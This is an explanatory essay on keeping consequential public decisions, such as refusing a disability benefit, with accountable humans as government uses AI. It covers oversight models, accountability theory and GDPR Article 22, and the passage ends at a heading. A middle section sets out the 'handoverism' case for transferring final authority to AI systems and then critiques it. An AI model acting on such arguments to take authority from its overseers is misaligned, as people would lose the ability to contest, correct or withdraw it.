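# Civic continuity: keeping final decisions with accountable humans as AI enters government and public life

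## What does it mean for an accountable human to have the final decision?

Civic continuity is the aim that identifiable people within lawful institutions continue to make consequential decisions, and answer for them, as the use of artificial intelligence (AI) grows. A consequential decision is one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person or the public, such as refusing a benefit, firing a worker or using force. This definition of civic continuity is a working one, because no law or scholarly work appears to define the term as a framework, but a number of proposals share the aim under other names. Civic continuity is separate from continuity of government, an older term for a state's planning to keep its essential functions going through a catastrophe such as a nuclear war.

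Keeping final decisions with accountable humans has become a practical matter because governments already use AI in work that affects people's rights. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* lists benefits administration, healthcare, procurement, cybersecurity and national security among the areas of American government where AI is spreading. The usual safeguard is to keep a person somewhere in the process. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes this as quickly becoming the default answer among US policymakers. Much of the safeguard's value depends on what that person is able to do.

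### One refusal, decided three ways

Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit. An AI system reads her form and medical records, compares them with the eligibility rules and recommends refusal. An official signs the refusal, and a letter goes out. Who made the decision depends almost entirely on what happened before the official signed, but the letter would look the same in any case.

Suppose the official opens the file and decides the case afresh. She reads the consultant's report and notices that the form records how far the applicant can walk, but not whether the applicant can do it again an hour later. She telephones the applicant and concludes that refusal is right after all. She agrees with the system, but the decision is hers because different facts would have led her to a different result. Agreement alone therefore doesn't prove rubber-stamping (approving a system's output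 without assessing the case). An official who agrees with a good system 98 times in 100 may be doing her job properly.

Even when a human decides, the system may have chosen which records to put in the file or written the summary at the top. Santoro (2026) points out in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that the human reviewer often appears only at the end of the process, looking at outputs that earlier objectives and constraints have already shaped. A reviewer who carefully weighs only what the software selected decides less than she thinks. To decide afresh, she needs the underlying evidence and the freedom to ask for more.

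If the same official has 140 recommendations to review in a seven-hour day, she has three minutes for each. She can accept a recommendation by pressing a key, but to decide otherwise she must write out her reasons and perhaps explain to her manager why her numbers are down. The National's *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier* (2026), an opinion piece from Abu Dhabi, describes a hypothetical caseworker in much the same position, who once read every request in full and now reads the supporting notes a little less closely each month. When someone misses a deadline because of a hospital stay, the system applies the policy correctly and recommends refusing the request. The case calls for an exception, but the caseworker accepts the recommendation as she always does.

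In that story, a test of the software's accuracy would have found no error, and the rules still allowed the caseworker to make an exception. Legally, she refused the disability benefit, since her name is on the letter. In practice, the system produced the result, and the people who tuned it and the manager who set the length of her queue probably had the most influence over that result.

In the last case, the official never sees the application. She approved a policy that sets which evidence counts and what score leads to refusal, and the system issues the letters. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) considers a chief executive who sets a strategy while an AI system carries it out through thousands of small decisions that nobody reviews, and concludes that the executive's authority has become nominal in practice. The paper argues that most of the power lies in choosing, moment by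 moment, how to pursue a goal, rather than in setting it.

That seems too strong for some policies and about right for this one. A legislature can set a pension age without looking at a single pensioner, and few people would say that the computer checking dates of birth has taken over the decision, because the rule leaves nothing to judge. But a rule that grants support to people who cannot "reliably" carry out daily tasks requires somebody to judge what "reliably" means for a woman whose condition changes from week to week. If no official does so, the scoring method determines the result by default, and no identifiable person has decided her case, even though the official decided the policy.

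### Authority on paper and authority in use

These examples show that formal and practical authority can be separated. Formal authority is the recognised power to make, change or refuse a decision, and practical authority is the means to use that power. For civic continuity, final authority requires both.

In practice, according to FedScoop, a reviewer needs information, expertise, time, and enough institutional support to challenge the system. A reviewer who lacks any one of these can still satisfy a rule that requires a human reviewer. If she has all of them and the power to reach a different result, her involvement counts as meaningful. Spatola similarly distinguishes the technical ability to intervene before a decision becomes final from the working conditions that make scrutiny possible. The official with 140 files can intervene, but the working conditions allow very little scrutiny.

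Conversely, a contractor who adjusts the score at which the system recommends refusal may change the outcome for thousands of applicants without formal authority over any of them. Power can shift in this way without anyone intending it. IAPP's *AI governance beyond compliance* describes how, once a system runs efficiently, questioning its assumptions becomes socially harder, and people increasingly follow its output in practice while keeping their authority on paper. These are mostly commentators' observations, which make a gap between formal authority and practical influence plausible but do not measure how wide it usually is. Nor do they measure how much of it is due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

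Authority over single cases also has a limit, because reversing one decision doesn't fix the system that produced it. An official who reverses a mistaken refusal helps one applicant. If the mistake comes from the way the system reads a certain kind of medical report, everyone else with that kind of report will still be refused. This is why FedScoop includes among the elements of governance a person who can suspend the whole system and who accepts responsibility when it fails. That person will seldom be the official who decides individual cases.

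### Causing a decision and answering for it

Many people helped cause the refusal. A doctor wrote a terse report, a legislature chose the eligibility criteria, an engineer selected the training data, a manager bought the software, and an official signed the decision. Contributing to the refusal does not by itself make any of them accountable for it.

Scholars of public administration commonly use a definition from Mark Bovens of Utrecht University. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This process usually has three stages. In the benefit case, the official would tell a tribunal what she did and why,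 the tribunal would question whether her reasons were adequate, and it would then reach a judgement, which could have consequences for her or for the decision.

For that last stage, Bovens holds that sanctions must be possible, since otherwise the actor is merely supplying information, but nobody has to impose them. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because a definition limited to formal penalties would leave out the many ombudsmen who have no formal power to punish anyone but are good at obtaining redress. The consequences also need not come from the forum itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

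Later writers often shorten this scheme. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, credits Bovens with three components: transparency (outsiders can see the reasoning and the actions), answerability (a forum can require a justification) and sanctionability (poor performance can bring consequences). The shorthand is convenient as long as readers don't mistake transparency for the whole of accountability. Bovens says that transparency is not enough, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. An agency could publish its scoring rules in full and still have no one whom an applicant or a judge could require to justify the decision to refuse her.

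*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who says accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to the conduct, and having the capacity to sanction it. A log of every step an AI system took would help establish the facts, but it could not supply the standards or the body that applies them.

Accountability and authority can also exist without each other. An official whose refusals no tribunal may review has authority but answers to nobody. The official with the queue risks having accountability without real authority, because she may face discipline for a wrong refusal that she had three minutes to consider. Placing a human in the process may thus create a scapegoat who does not really make the decision. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) call this a "moral crumple zone",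 a term they take from writing on clinical AI and which refers to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Their examples are clinicians and patients who take the blame for failures that began in an opaque system.

Bovens allows the accountable actor to be an organisation or an individual, but civic continuity requires an identifiable person who must explain a decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. It requires a person because an agency can apologise and pay compensation while everyone inside it says that the system produced the result. As The National observes, an applicant whose request fails wants to know who decided and whom she can ask to reconsider. The named person must have practical authority over the decision, not just sign it, because otherwise an agency could name its most junior employee.

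The forum also needs certain abilities. Rost, writing about hypothetical systems far more capable than people, argues that the authority to override such a system must rest with identifiable human institutions, and that using it must not require abilities those institutions lack. The same applies to simpler software. A tribunal that cannot find out how a score of 41 was produced can hear the official's explanation but has little to test that explanation against.

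### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Human oversight is any arrangement in which people monitor an AI system and can intervene. Policy documents usually describe its forms with three phrases: "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human in command". Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate each with examples from clinical trials. With a human in the loop, a person takes an active part in the decision process. For example, a system screens candidates for a trial and a researcher checks its selections. With a human on the loop, the system works by itself while people monitor it and step in when something looks wrong. For example, software processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes on those it cannot handle. A human in command has ultimate authority over the system, including its objectives.

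These categories can overlap. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe command as authority at the level of governance, but in their example a researcher approves, changes or rejects a system's predictions of safety risks, which is hard to distinguish from being in the loop. The term "in command" is clearer if it refers only to whoever decides what the system is for, and whether and when to use it.

Applied to the disability claim, the phrases distinguish the arrangements by the person's place in the process, but reveal little about what she can do from there. The official who reads the whole file and the official who clears 140 files a day are both in the loop. The official who only sets the policy is on the loop if she watches the results and can step in, but if she never looks again, she is not on the loop under either reading of the phrase. Kandikatla and Radeljić would reserve on-the-loop supervision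 for low-risk systems, and refusing someone an income is hardly low-risk.

### Four tests

Since the labels leave so much open, it is better to ask four things of any arrangement, whatever name it goes by:

1. Is there a named decider, a particular person whose decision this is?
2. Can that person depart from the system's output, in practice as well as in law?
3. Can the affected person challenge the result and have it changed? (This is contestability.)
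4. Can some body require an explanation from the decider and impose consequences?

The three versions of the benefit refusal give different answers.

| Test | Official decides afresh | Official approves a queue | Official sets only the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named decider | Yes | Yes, on the letter | For the policy; nobody for the case |
| Can depart from the output | Yes, if she sees the evidence | In law; seldom in three minutes | Only by changing the policy or stopping the system |
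| Applicant can challenge | If an appeal exists; the official can give her own reasons | If an appeal exists; the reasons on file are the system's | If an appeal exists; no official can explain the individual result |
| Body can impose consequences | Yes, if a forum has jurisdiction | Yes, though perhaps on someone who had little choice | For the policy, if a forum will examine it |

The lower two rows depend largely on institutions outside the official's office. A strong appeal can correct much of what went wrong earlier. If a tribunal hears the woman's claim from the beginning and can award the benefit, a person does eventually decide her case, even though nobody did at the start. But she has to appeal first, and she may be ill, short of money, or convinced by an official-looking letter that there is no point. Relying on the third test to make up for failing the second leaves the work of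 finding errors to the people least able to do it.

The second test is also a matter of degree, and it is the hardest to check from outside. A statute can show who has the power to depart from a recommendation, but we need evidence about behaviour to know whether that person ever uses it, and in the right cases.

There are two kinds of proposals for meeting these tests. One bars AI from making the decision and limits it to gathering and displaying information. Apolitical's *New Civic Capacities Alignment Theory Introduced* describes this division of labour as "AI illuminates. Humans judge. Lawful institutions decide." The other lets AI act under delegated authority, within limits set by people who can withdraw that authority and remain answerable for its use.

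## Why should people keep the final say if an AI system decides better?

Both kinds of proposal assume that people should keep final authority. That is easy to accept while AI systems make obvious mistakes, but harder to defend if a system makes fewer mistakes than officials do. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 people who qualify for the disability benefit apply for it. Officials would wrongly refuse 120 of them, and an AI system would wrongly refuse 40. Anyone who defends leaving the decisions with officials has to justify 80 more people going without money the law entitles them to.

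### The case for handover

In a handover, people transfer final authority to AI systems, and not only the work of preparing decisions or carrying them out. A detailed recent case for it comes from a pseudonymous blogger, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought. It rests on four premises:

1. AI systems will come to make better decisions than people.
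2. People's bad decisions have victims, possibly in enormous numbers.
3. What matters most about a way of making decisions is how good the decisions are.
4. Letting people overrule the better decider would bring their errors back.

Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Evolution did not select for morality, but developers build AI systems with moral aims in mind, so the systems' compassion and scruples may not be limited in the same way. Intelligence will matter because there will be harder problems to solve, such as technology that lets a small group threaten a whole civilisation. Some threats may also move faster than any person can decide. Bentham's Bulldog has the impression, without having measured it, that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would probably make better decisions than most presidents if it were coherent enough for the office,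 which it is not.

Nearly every past society practised systematic discrimination, started needless wars or routinely tortured prisoners. It would be surprising if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that we may be neglecting the suffering of wild animals, and may come to neglect digital minds (conscious software, if such a thing is possible), which could one day vastly outnumber humans.

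The third premise is that democratic participation is valuable mainly for its results. We already elect representatives to decide for us, bar children from voting, and would not ask people who know nothing about cancer to vote on which treatments to develop. On the fourth premise, Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto to letting a novice overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People would probably also reject the system's advice where they most need it, because the moral errors that remain are the ones they are least willing to give up.

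The essay sets conditions for handing over final decisions, including strong evidence that the AI systems are not hiding other aims, skill in moral philosophy, stable preferences, a willingness to revise their values, and a record of good decisions in low-stakes work such as running a company. It says current systems lack stable preferences, so none of this is a case for handing over today.

The chess comparison is weaker than it looks. When an official and a system disagree about a yes-or-no decision, one of them is right, so a veto improves decisions as long as more than half of the official's overrides are correct and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. A novice overriding Carlsen's moves would fail that test badly, but an official who phones the applicant and learns information the system didn't have might pass it. Whether real reviewers pass it is an empirical question.

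Moral philosophy also differs from chess in having no equivalent of checkmate to settle who is right. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of population ethics, the study of how to value lives that do not yet exist, where one leading theory's ideal world could be actively bad according to another. Bentham's Bulldog infers that people are unlikely to find the answers by themselves, but the same difficulty makes it hard for anyone to check an AI system's answers. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems have become better at philosophy than the best humans, and then asking those systems whether objective moral truths exist. But those philosophers cannot agree on the answers themselves. The accuracy argument is therefore strongest where a clear standard exists, such as whether the system misread a medical report, and weakest on questions of value, where Bentham's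 Bulldog most wants people to step back.

### The dispute over "handoverism"

In November 2026 people argued publicly about the idea under the name "handoverism". The blogger Scott Alexander defended several versions of it in *Against Against Handover*, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI*, part of a series by an investor who opposes the idea. In one, an AI system called "President Claude" wins an election. In another, the "Parliament of Angels", every person has an AI representative that votes as that person would after thousands of hours of study. In the most extreme, people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit.

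These versions differ in whether anyone can take the power back. Voters could dismiss President Claude, as long as elections continued and the system could not control them. The representatives in the Parliament of Angels would act for the people they represent. Nobody could dismiss the godlike AI, so an argument against it may not apply to the other two.

Some people expect a handover of authority to AI without wanting one. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, which Dean Ball of OpenAI adapted from a lecture at Harvard, describes a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and run the factories. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to give the AI control, and competition pushes other companies to do the same. Each delegation makes sense by itself, but together they leave people with little authority over their own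 civilisation. Ball rejects that future but admits that a convincing alternative is hard to describe. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, goes further and says the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people). These are doubts about whether people can keep authority, which is a separate question from whether they should.

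Axios reported that executives at rival companies were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding that view in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. Amodei wrote that defenders of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions than democracy can deliver since ancient Greece and Rome. He doubts they are right, but argues that even if they were, legitimacy and self-determination should not give way to efficiency or security. He applies the same argument to government by AI. He often welcomes automation in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he distinguishes from governing.

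Amodei has a commercial interest in reassuring the public, but the comparison with autocracy deserves an answer from anyone who favours handover. However, it gives no reason why legitimacy outranks efficiency, and the 80 applicants might reasonably ask for one.

### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund put the basic objection to the expert as a question: you might be correct, but what makes you boss? Knowing what someone ought to do doesn't give you the right to make her do it. A surgeon may know far better than a patient whether an operation is wise, but still may not operate on a competent adult who refuses. Hyperdimensional makes the same point about citizenship, which people keep even if a neighbour has better judgement.

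In each of the examples in favour of handover, somebody defers to better judgement, but that judgement alone doesn't create a permanent right to rule. Voters can remove their representatives. Children gain the vote when they grow up, without having to show that they have become wise. Patients don't choose which cancer drugs a laboratory develops, but they may refuse to take them.

An opponent can make the good objection that a patient who refuses surgery risks her own life, while a voter or an official who decides badly harms other people who never agreed to suffer from the mistake. Somebody has to decide who gets the benefit, and if nobody can have the consent of everyone affected, the opponent would choose whoever makes the fewest mistakes. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz provides a respectable basis for this argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he held that an authority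 is normally legitimate when people who follow its directions do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, than they would by relying on their own judgement. A sufficiently good AI system might meet that description.

However, Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and how a community governs itself is plausibly one of them. Someone also has to apply his test. People who accept an authority because it serves them better need a way to find out whether it still does, and to withdraw if it does not.

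So accuracy can justify using a system, and can even make it irresponsible to ignore one. But it doesn't settle who may put the system in charge, set the standard for judging its accuracy, or remove it. Those powers make up authority over a system. Authority over a case is the narrower power to decide or change the result for one person. The official who reads the applicant's file has authority over her case, and the minister who can switch off the software has authority over the system. Many arguments for "human control" leave unclear which kind of authority they support, and the four that follow do not all support the same kind.

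### Reasons that people can assess

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that political power is legitimate only when its holders use it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. The central idea of this tradition, which philosophers call public reason, is that people who compel others owe them a justification they can assess. An official who tells the applicant only that "the system is usually right" has not explained why she in particular has no income.

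John Danaher has applied a similar idea to algorithms. As Laas explains in *algokraatia ohust*, an Estonian radio commentary, Danaher holds that legitimate decision procedures must involve people and be intelligible to them. Growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting people's participation and understanding. Danaher thinks this threat grows unnoticed because the systems are efficient, convenient and accurate enough to be attractive.

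Requiring decisions to be understandable does not obviously favour human officials. An official may not know why she distrusted an applicant, and she may have thought of her written reasons afterwards. An AI system could give every applicant a clear explanation in their own language, which few agencies can afford to have staff do. An opponent could argue that if AI systems did this, the requirement would favour them over human officials.

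It would do so only if the explanation matched what produced the result. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that agencies with unchanged incentives may use AI to produce better-looking justifications rather than better decisions. A fluent refusal letter that gives the wrong grounds is worse than a clumsy but accurate one, because the applicant will prepare her appeal around them. An independent person has to be able to test the explanation, for example by changing one fact in the file and checking whether the result changes as the letter implies.

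Public reason thus requires rules that people can understand and debate, and reasons that someone can check. Neither requires an official to decide every claim. Danaher also demands that people participate, but they can do so by making the rules and hearing appeals. Rawls was concerned mainly with constitutional essentials and basic justice, so applying his standard to each benefit letter extends it beyond his main concern.

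Public reason does conflict with handover when an AI system reaches moral conclusions that most people reject. Bentham's Bulldog expects the best future to look bizarre and alien to us, and considers this a reason not to leave the decision to humans. On Rawls's view, it is a reason not to impose that future on them. An opponent will reply that the abolition of slavery once looked bizarre too, and that slaves could not wait until their owners were convinced. That is a real drawback of the view. But abolitionists had reasons that their contemporaries could examine, and enslaved people could state their own case. An AI system that made a discovery about ethics could argue for it in the same way, and public reason would only forbid it to use power instead of persuasion.

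### Someone who must answer

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall describes holding someone responsible as a relation in which one person addresses a demand to another who can recognise it and respond. Software that issues a refusal cannot take part in that relation, at least at present. Andreas Matthias points out the practical consequence in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). When a machine learns its own rules, its maker and operator may be unable to predict what it will do, and blaming either of them then seems unfair.

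The obvious remedy is to sanction the organisation that deploys the system. Employers are already legally liable for much of what their employees do at work, even when the employers did nothing wrong themselves. A court could order an agency to compensate the applicant, reopen every similar case or stop using the software. For the applicant, this may be better than disciplining an official who has little money and no power to change the system. The law can also make an organisation pay for harm that nobody foresaw, which helps when the system's behaviour is hard to predict.

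This meets much of the answerability argument, but not all of it. When a court fines a public agency, taxpayers pay, and the agency may take the money from the budget for the people the system harmed. An organisation can explain itself only through its members, so sanctioning it works best when the law also identifies the person who approved the system, set the conditions for its use and had the power to stop it. That person can justify the decision to deploy the system even if she cannot explain every output.

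Answerability therefore requires human authority over the system, and someone who can look into an individual case when the applicant complains. It is no reason to put a human signature on every decision, since the signer may be legally responsible while controlling very little. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, also warns of this.

An AI system might some day be able to understand a complaint, give its true reasons and change its conduct, which is much of what we expect of a good official before a tribunal. But it would still need a forum to answer to, and Bentham's Bulldog says that a handover would eventually mean giving AI systems control over the legal system. They would then control any court that heard a complaint against them and, however capable they were, would not have to answer to anybody else.

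### Power that people can contest

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives a reason for people to keep the final say even if the AI system never makes a mistake. On Pettit's account, one person dominates another if she can interfere in the other's life at will, whether or not she ever does. His standard example is the slave of a kind master. The slave may live comfortably and do as he likes, but only while the master permits it, and he has good reason to keep the master in a good mood. He is unfree because the master holds this power over him, however kind the master is.

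A benevolent AI ruler would be like the kind master. Ball compares people in this situation to passengers in a very nice car who have no control over where it is going. This lack of control also best explains why Amodei's comparison with autocracy has force, because an autocrat who happens to govern well still holds power that his subjects cannot check.

Non-domination does not require people to make every decision. Pettit accepts that the state can interfere with people without dominating them if they can control how it does so. In a benefits system, having an official make the first decision matters much less than having an appeal. Software could make that decision and the system could still satisfy Pettit, provided that the applicant could appeal to someone independent with the power to change the result, and that citizens could alter or withdraw the system through their institutions.

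Some reformers would remove the right to appeal. In Programmable Mutter's *The downside of robot solutionism*, Henry Farrell disputes a leading article in *The Economist*, which argued that AI-drafted complaints and appeals will overwhelm the British state. The article proposed cutting back procedural rights and using AI to replace the whole cycle of applications, decisions and appeals. Benefits systems, for instance, would devise personalised help instead of processing claims. The problem of volume is real. Farrell cites American health insurance, where doctors use AI to contest refusals and one physician expects insurers to use AI to refuse more effectively. But although an applicant might well be better off with a personalised package, she would have no claim to make and no decision to appeal, so she would depend entirely on the goodwill of whoever designed it.

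Bentham's Bulldog offers two safeguards against the abuse of power. Governments could require leading AI systems from several companies to agree before a plan goes ahead, and, if handover comes early, the law could let people take back control through a process modeled on a constitutional convention. The first safeguard would make it harder for one company to impose its interests, but it would give the people affected no power of their own. The second would give them power, but it is hard to reconcile with the chess comparison, because people who are too ignorant to veto one decision are presumably too ignorant to dismiss the decider. If they may dismiss the decider anyway, they still have final authority and have only delegated its use.

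Two objections remain. The first is that human authority can dominate too. Parekh thinks that over the next decade, power is more likely to pass to a handful of AI companies and the governments that regulate them than to AI systems. Pettit's argument applies equally to those companies and governments, so it supports authority that ordinary people can contest, and gives an executive no special standing for being human. The second is that if AI systems came to have interests of their own, ruling them without their consent would also be domination. That would be a reason for people to share power with them, but not to give it up. Equal votes might still take power away from people, because software can copy itself and whoever could make the most copies would control a majority.

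### One error everywhere

The last reply accepts that accuracy is what matters and questions how advocates measure it. It draws on the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Without independence the benefit can disappear, since a thousand copies of one system that make the same errors are no more reliable than a single copy.

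Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman point out in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that a job applicant rejected under one company's arbitrary rule can apply elsewhere. But if every company uses the same software, the same rule may shut her out of a whole field.

The disability example shows how large the effect could be if everyone wrongly refused by the first decider appeals, each decider keeps the error rate given earlier, and the deciders' errors are independent.

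| First decision | Appeal | Eligible people still refused, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Same AI system | 40 |
| Official | Different official | About 14 |
| AI system | Official | About 5 |
| AI system | Different AI system | About 2 |

Two fallible officials, one reviewing the other, do better than one accurate system that checks its own work. The system reviewed by an official does better still, even though the official is three times as likely as the system to be wrong. A second decision-maker helps less in practice, because many people do not appeal and errors are never fully independent. A vague medical report, for example, will mislead almost anyone. The second decision still helps as long as it corrects some of the mistakes.

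The bottom row is awkward for defenders of human authority because it suggests that applicants are protected by having a different decider, which need not be human. Defenders can answer that two systems trained on the same records may share the same blind spots, while an official can find facts that are in no record. That answer is about present systems and may not hold for future ones. By itself, then, the argument from correlated error requires a variety of deciders and someone with authority over the systems who looks for repeated errors and can stop them, but it does not require a person to decide any case. One advantage of a single system is that once somebody finds an error, one correction can fix it everywhere.

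### What human bias changes

Officials can be prejudiced, tired or cruel, and an applicant who meets a prejudiced one may wish a machine were deciding instead. Of the four replies, bias most weakens the argument from correlated error, because officials who share a prejudice do not make independent mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog's list of historical wrongs consists largely of errors that whole societies made together. In a country where nearly every official distrusts the same minority, an appeal from one official to another may achieve little.

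The other three replies still hold, because bias is one of the things they are meant to control. A prejudiced official who invents a reason has not justified her decision, and the remedy is to let others test her reasons. If she can ruin an applicant's life without fear of reversal, she dominates him in Pettit's sense. Evidence of human bias is therefore a strong argument against trusting unaided officials and a good argument for using AI to detect unequal treatment, but it doesn't show that the AI system should be free from challenge. Laas mentions that Dutch attempts to detect benefit fraud automatically and American attempts to predict crime failed because the algorithms were inaccurate and themselves biased.

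### When a person must decide the case

Software could make the first decision and still meet most of what the four replies require, if people control the system and an applicant can get an independent human hearing. Many defenders of human judgement want a stronger conclusion, but they need a further argument to insist that a person be involved in every case.

One such argument applies when nobody can repair the harm. An appeal can restore a benefit with back payments, although the applicant may have lost her home in the meantime. When a decision could kill someone, people have to be able to contest it before it is made, because no appeal can undo a death. Another argument applies when the rule itself is unsettled, as with the word "reliably" in the disability rules. There is no correct answer yet for the software to match, so someone with public authority has to choose one. Once a tribunal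 has settled the point in enough cases, however, a system might apply it more faithfully than officials do.

Even when decisions are irreversible, if an AI system makes fewer fatal mistakes than a person, more people will die if a person must decide, and they won't be able to contest that either. Anyone who still wants a person to decide must hold that people owe it to each other to make some decisions themselves, whatever the error rates. That is a claim about how people should treat each other, and measuring accuracy can't prove or refute it.

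## What do laws outside the United States require?

Most lawmakers outside the United States let software make decisions in some circumstances, subject to conditions, and give the affected person a way to reach a human afterwards. They have not reserved whole classes of decisions for people. Two rules go further. Canada's federal government requires a person to make the final decision in its most serious cases, and the European Union (EU) requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications.

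EU law is the most detailed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions about people that organisations make using those people's personal data. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI systems and the organisations that build and use them.

### When software may decide alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the EU set out three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, automated processing alone must produce it, and it must have such effects. Refusing someone a disability benefit is plainly a decision with legal effects, so the dispute would be about whether software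 alone made it.

The GDPR does not define "solely" in Article 22. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens without human intervention. The EU's data protection regulators hold in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) that an organisation cannot escape the rule by fabricating human involvement. An agency therefore could not avoid Article 22 by having an official press a key before each letter goes out, though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a computer-generated profile without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

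The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, when it heard claims from drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

By that standard, Article 22 does not apply when the official reads the applicant's file and telephones her. It probably still applies when an official has only three minutes for each file, regardless of her formal role. But the test is all or nothing. Once an official's involvement counts as meaningful, the applicant loses Article 22's special rights, even if software shaped the file that the official read. She keeps only her general data rights and whatever right of appeal she has under national benefits law.

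An organisation may let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A benefits agency has no contract with an applicant, and consent means little from someone who needs the money, so in practice the agency needs a law. Article 22 also restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, including health records. For these decisions, the agency needs safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This restriction applies to nearly all disability claims, because medical records are the main evidence.

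Where software may lawfully decide alone, the affected person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 spells out these rights only for decisions based on a contract or consent, but the Court of Justice of the EU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide them too. The person who intervenes works for the organisation that made the decision, and usually becomes involved only when the affected person asks. Article 22 does not set a minimum time for the review or require the reviewer to be independent of the colleagues who chose the software. One of the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, adds that the affected person should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties by themselves.

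Scholars used to disagree about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that belongs to the individual. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) explain in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the choice has far-reaching consequences. If it were only a right to object, an agency could automate every refusal and wait for complaints, and applicants who did not know that software had decided their cases would not know to object. The Court settled the point in SCHUFA by calling the provision a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody objects.

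### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

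If that last claim was right and only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA did not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might have owed her one but could not have supplied it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Both companies could have followed the rules and still left OQ with no way to get an explanation.

The Court of Justice of the EU avoided this result by treating the score itself as the decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It found that SCHUFA produced the score by automated profiling, so it did not need to examine what the bank's employees did with the score. To assess the score's effects, it relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. When a third party "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating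 the score is already an automated decision, and it is unlawful unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception. The German court had serious doubts, because the statute regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

The ruling matters for civic continuity because the Court considered what determined the outcome, regardless of who signed the decision. Suppose a contractor scores disability claims, and the agency's officials refuse nearly everyone who scores below 40. By the Court's reasoning, the contractor makes an automated decision each time it issues a score, even though an official signs every letter. The contractor would then need a legal basis for deciding and have to explain its scoring to the applicant.

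Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was far from obvious that a SCHUFA score is a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave to conclude that it is. Different facts could produce a different answer, and the Court gave no percentage or other measure for "strongly". A high rate of agreement between officials and the score cannot settle the matter by itself. A court would have to find out how the officials use the other evidence, and what they do when it contradicts the score. The best proof would probably be a record of the cases in which officials departed from the score, with their reasons.

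In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court described the kind of explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. A formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result could be. A disability applicant could use such an explanation to see which facts are worth disputing. If the scoring company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

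### Has the EU changed Article 22?

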